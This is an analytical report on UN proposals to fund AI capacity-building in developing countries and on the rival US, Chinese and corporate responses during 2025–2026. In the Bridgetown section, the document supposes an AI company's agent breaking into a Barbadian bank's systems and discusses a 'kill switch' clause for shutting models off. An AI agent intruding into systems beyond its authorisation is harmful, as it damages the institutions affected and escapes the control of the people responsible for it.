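A fund that depends on donations could fail in the same way as a company's promise, because donors can give less than they pledged, or stop when their budgets tighten or their governments change. If that happened, the Fund would have a committee and publish an annual report without having solved the problem.

The best reply is that once donors have paid into a pooled fund, they no longer control the money, and a committee that includes recipients decides how to use it under published rules. A company that offers a country free access to its model can end the offer next year, but it normally could not reclaim a centre that the Fund had already paid for. Voluntary giving can also last. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria cannot tax anyone, yet its donors have renewed their pledges every few years for more than two decades.

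This reply holds for money the Fund has received but is much weaker for money donors have only pledged. The most important choice is therefore whether the Fund collects its $1 billion to $3 billion before it starts or relies on fresh donations each year. Guterres planned for the Fund to be short-lived, so donors could feasibly pay in full at the start, which would remove much of the risk that they change their minds. He mentioned an "initial commitment" but did not require donors to pay it in advance.

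### A panel and a dialogue, but no money

On 26 August 2025, eight weeks after the financing report, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created the two bodies that governments had committed to in the Compact, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and limited both to non-military uses. It does not mention the Fund or the financing report.

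The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China cannot fill the Panel with their own experts. The Panel reports every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments how wide the AI divide is but cannot recommend that they pay to narrow it.

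The Global Dialogue is open to every government and meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise each meeting. The co-chairs of the second meeting, in 2027, must also consult governments on shared priorities for the review of the Compact. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether to continue with both bodies. The Dialogue's stated aims include closing digital divides, but on capacity, governments agreed only to discuss making better use of existing schemes.

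The UN Secretariat has to support both bodies within its existing resources. Governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions to the travel costs of participants from developing countries, so a poor country's participation could depend on a donation. The resolution calls for these contributions to be made public.

At the first informal consultations on the Dialogue, on 13 January 2026, the G77 said that talks on governing AI must come with adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". It welcomed Guterres's financing report but did not name a sum or ask for binding contributions. It also wanted governments' priorities to be central to the outcome, which would limit companies' influence in a forum that is also open to them.

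### The $3 billion call in New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Guterres called for a fund to build skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries (Guterres, 2026, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). His target was $3 billion, the top of the range he had given in July. He said the General Assembly had encouraged him, though it had only asked him for options.

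He said the $3 billion was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". That is true only of a company with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon, and the comparison is with revenue, not profit. Still, the sum is small by the industry's standards. The Scientific Panel later projected that five American companies would spend $770 billion in 2026, or $3 billion about every day and a half.

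Governments did not take up the request in the summit's declaration. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) contains the word "voluntary" ten times but mentions no fund or sum of money. Its signatories "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. In diplomacy, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without necessarily agreeing to do what it says. The signatories also recognise or take note of a collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy, a shared store of safety tools and a network of scientific institutions. These could help a country that has the staff and computers to use them.

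Ninety countries have endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include China as well as the United States, which had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit in Paris. The weak wording probably made it easier for both to endorse. Only 12 African states have endorsed the declaration, although 52 had signed the Kigali declaration ten months earlier. On money, the governments said only that they "look forward to continued cooperation" in turning their aspirations into concrete actions.

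## March to December 2026: what developing countries demand and how the leaders answer

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 outside organisations, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. The organisers had spent six months collecting views, including more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in these submissions, while most others put safety first. Developing countries make up about two-thirds of the UN's members, so the governments' ranking probably reflects their priorities.

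Guterres opened the meeting by calling for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The demands from the Global South differed mainly in how binding they would make that guarantee.

### From voluntary money to mandated transfers

The G77, represented by Uruguay, made the mildest demands. It wanted capacity-building to become "a permanent pillar of international cooperation", with support for universities, research centres and regulators as well as training courses. It also said that financing should become an integral part of AI governance, but it asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", wording that governments had already agreed in the Compact. Because the funding would be voluntary, donors could stop providing it even if capacity-building were made permanent.

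The G77 may have good tactical reasons for this caution. A government that adopted the Compact can hardly object to language it has already accepted, and a group this large can only ask for what all its members accept. The G77 also speaks for China, which would be an obvious contributor to any compulsory scheme. The group's test of success was whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. Because the test has no number or date, a training partnership for one more country would arguably meet it.

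The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, a think tank, is firmer. It argued that technology transfer should be "mandated" and paired with technical assistance. It asked governments to establish the Fund, treat AI training data as a sovereign resource and aim for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". An auditor can check whether a computing centre opened and who uses it, but a permanent pillar is harder to check.

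The South Centre did not say who would impose the transfers, or on whom. The Dialogue has no power to impose them. One precedent is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires rich members to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. The companies themselves don't have to transfer anything. Under a similar rule for AI, governments might offer tax breaks to firms that share their technology, but a firm could still decide that its best model was worth more.

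Two civil society networks asked for the most. The Global Digital Justice Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South, and the Global South Alliance has 26 members in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They want governments to apply the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. This principle from environmental law became famous through the 1992 UN climate convention. All countries share a duty to protect the climate, but those that did more of the damage and have more money owe more. The richest countries agreed in the convention to help pay for the others' efforts.

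For AI, the networks want global commitments to pay for locally led infrastructure and models in the South, on grounds similar to those in the climate talks. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they argue that southern communities supply the AI industry with cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water but have no say in how it develops. This gives poorer countries a claim based on their contribution as well as their need. The amount owed would be difficult to calculate, though, because there is no agreed measure of what an AI company owes for the work of the people who labelled its data, whereas scientists can count a country's past emissions in tonnes.

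The principle would also cause trouble inside the G77. The climate convention treats China as a developing country, but the networks say Chinese and American corporations dominate AI. If responsibility were based on computing power, China would pay the second-largest share.

The networks also proposed a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility with a central hub and research centres around the world, open to researchers from developing countries. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would be a strong model if governments copied its rules. Its member states pay according to national income, and each has one vote. Members can leave, but none can change the budget alone. CERN's members pay for a laboratory that their own scientists use, but the main contributors to an AI version would be paying largely for other countries' researchers. Their governments would find that spending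 much harder to defend at home.

### What the co-chairs' summary kept

Nobody negotiated a text at the meeting, but the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, summarised it and saw four areas of "emerging convergence". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), sets them out. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as obtain access. The second is that divides in computing power, data and skills persist, so sustained investment and access to technology are "essential". The other two concern human rights, especially the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

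The co-chairs accepted developing countries' diagnosis of the problem, putting first the distinction between access and capacity that the G77 and the South Centre had both drawn. But the four areas include no fund, no duty to transfer technology, no differentiated responsibilities and no public compute, and they leave open who should make the essential investment. The co-chairs also described a slightly smaller role for the UN, calling it a "distinctive convening platform", whereas the G77 had called it the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI.

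Some of this was unavoidable, since a summary of what countries agree on has to leave out whatever a large group opposes. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the Dialogue can be useful without being binding if it links smaller coalitions and helps countries use compatible standards. A developer in Kenya could then prove once that a product is safe, without paying for a new certificate in every market. This would help, but the developer would still need computing power to build the product.

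### The United States offers exports and partnerships

The United States does not accept that the UN should govern AI. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he had given his main reason in New Delhi in February, saying that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would spoil the benefits of adopting AI.

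The American objection to global governance is fair for some proposals. A global licensing body could well delay a hospital in Ghana that wanted a new diagnostic tool. But a fund that trained the hospital's staff would not regulate anyone, so the objection doesn't by itself count against the Fund. The G77 may have made it easier to reject financing and governance together by asking for one as part of the other.

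The State Department's Jacob Helberg offered what he called "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to global governance. He told a summit in Washington in June that countries need to be able to contribute to future breakthroughs, but need not control every layer of technology within their borders, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said they can gain this ability through partnerships among free-market economies. The G77 similarly wants its members to shape technology as well as use it, but the two sides disagree over whether trade and investment will make that possible.

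The export programme is the commercial part of this offer. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI, from chips and data systems to models and applications. Groups of companies put the packages together, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans and guarantees. A country with money could buy working systems this way long before any UN fund opened, but the poorest countries are the least attractive customers.

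The summit in Washington was for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It has 24 signatories and some money of its own. Tanner and colleagues describe a call for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, or $150 million at most. The grants will pay for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs offices. Panama may get better customs technology, but a cargo-tracking system has little to do with the capacity that the G77 asked for.

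America's partners also depend on decisions in Washington after they have paid. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. A foreign ministry that had built a service on either model would have lost that service, regardless of the terms of its contract with the supplier.

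The US government does cooperate where it sees a direct interest. It has been talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), and it has a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. Both efforts address dangers that could reach the United States. Supporters of the Fund might therefore do better to present it as protection against attacks that spread from poorly defended countries than as a matter of fairness.

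### China offers an organisation

China's answer is a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July, ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, which brings the total to at least 34.

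China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims under the agreement are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. The agreement also refers to "joint contribution for shared benefit". A treaty is a firmer basis for sharing than a company's mission statement, but it binds governments only to what it specifies, and none of these aims obliges China to supply a set amount of money or computing power.

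WAICO's aims also don't specify who makes decisions, which may matter more to a small member than the number of signatories. If each member had one vote, the African founders could help to outvote China. If votes were weighted by contributions, or every decision needed consensus, China could block whatever it disliked. Depending on those rules, WAICO could become an institutional guarantee or a channel for Chinese aid.

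China has made some more practical offers. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, the country's planning agency published examples of successful AI use from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including computing. Chinese companies also release many open-weight models, and Chatham House says other countries are choosing between these and proprietary American systems. For a university with its own machines, a Chinese model may be the most dependable offer so far from either China or the United States, because nobody can switch it off once it has been downloaded.

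At the Security Council, China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China is thus much closer to the G77's position than the United States is. Holding this position has cost China little money, since the G77 has asked only for voluntary contributions.

### The companies want faster adoption

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the same Security Council meeting that AI's risks now require government intervention and not just self-regulation (Swartz, 2026, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*). Their firms' promises to share are also self-regulated, but asking for safety rules does not commit them to binding rules on sharing. A safety standard that applies to every company leaves none at a disadvantage, whereas if only one company gave away a share of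 its revenue, it would be poorer than its rivals.

The companies' main answer on benefits is diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use. According to allAfrica, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit by video in November that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that its diffusion needed to speed up, especially in the Global South. There is a good case for faster diffusion, because clinics and schools can't benefit from a tool they don't have, and people who use AI daily are better placed to find its faults and train others. Waiting for perfect safeguards would leave existing users, mostly in richer countries, further ahead.

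Faster diffusion would also bring Microsoft more customers for its cloud services. A country can still benefit from a sale that enriches the seller, but this commercial interest explains why companies would rather discuss adoption than control. A ministry could use AI in every office and still have no say over prices, updates or where its data goes.

Business groups accept part of this criticism. In the *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) from AfICTA, an alliance of African technology businesses, they agreed that countries need not only access but also infrastructure, skills and data. They said companies were already investing and asked governments for supportive policies. Companies and developing countries therefore largely agree on what is missing, but each side expects the other to act first.

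### Bridgetown and the right to switch off

In September Guterres told reporters that there was no time to prepare an AI summit for the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, but that one would make sense "at the right moment", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). On 23 November he and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues reported beforehand that the UN planned calls to action and pledges, but no negotiated outcome.

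Mottley made the most concrete demand. In a conversation at the summit that allAfrica reported, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents broke into a Barbadian bank's systems, and that Barbados needed a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency. She said the switch "has to be a condition of the sale." A buyer could write that condition into a contract without waiting for a UN agreement.

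Such a clause would be easiest to apply to a model that runs on the company's own servers, because it could oblige the company to stop serving Barbados on request. It would do little about a model that people had already downloaded, or an agent run from another country. Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company that disliked the clause could choose not to sell there. French President Emmanuel Macron argued similarly in a video message that companies should have to accept safety principles before they enter a market. The European Union, with about 450 million people, could get companies to accept such a condition. Caribbean governments would probably have to negotiate together.

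The kill switch would let Barbados stop a model, but it would not protect the country from losing one it needed. After the 18 days in June, a careful buyer would want a second clause that guaranteed notice or a replacement.

Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Several small countries could together make full use of a pool when none could do so alone, and they could run open models on it under their own laws. This would only partly remedy their dependence on foreign suppliers, because they would still have to buy the chips abroad. Somebody would also have to pay for replacements every few years.

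The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but it is not binding. Guterres separately asked governments to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help applying it. His envoy Gill had said earlier that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

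### Where developing countries differ

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, whereas five did so four years earlier. Developing countries agree that AI's benefits are currently distributed unfairly, but they disagree about whom to work with and what to ask for first.

Latin American countries are among those divided over partners. Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela signed up to China's organisation, while Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June. El Salvador did so less than two weeks before its diplomat co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, so a government may sensibly take offers from both sides. But a country that expects American chips or investment has less reason to push for a UN fund that the US government dislikes.

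Priorities also vary with what a country already has. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that governments reach "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. This needs expert time but very little money, so it could go ahead without donors. Barbados wants power over the products it buys. Brazil can offer help as well as ask for it, and its national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House. For a country without reliable electricity, these would probably all come second to basic finance.

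Governments and campaigners in the South don't always want the same thing either. The two civil society networks called for a moratorium on high-risk systems such as remote biometric recognition and spyware. Some southern governments buy those systems and might see a moratorium as one more outside limit on their access to technology.

### Where the Fund stands

Guterres said in Shanghai on 17 July that he would soon present recommendations for the Fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The Fund was still a proposal at the Bridgetown summit four months later. The UN had expected pledges there, but Xinhua's report of the outcome mentions the call for more investment and no money for the Fund.

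A related idea, a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, has moved faster. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it, and it resembles the training network the Advisory Body recommended in 2024. Governments can nominate centres they already run, so the network could start without new donors. But without a fund, the centres with the most to offer will tend to be in countries that could already pay for them.

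The Fund will also lose its main advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Governments asked him for financing options but never established a fund, so his successor could let the proposal drop without a vote. The successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that a new Secretary-General could give it less attention.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, at the same time as the high-level review of the Compact. Developing countries could use that review to ask for a fund with a sum and a date, as the first draft of the Compact did in 2024. The General Assembly has so far authorised no Dialogue after the second, so they may not get another.
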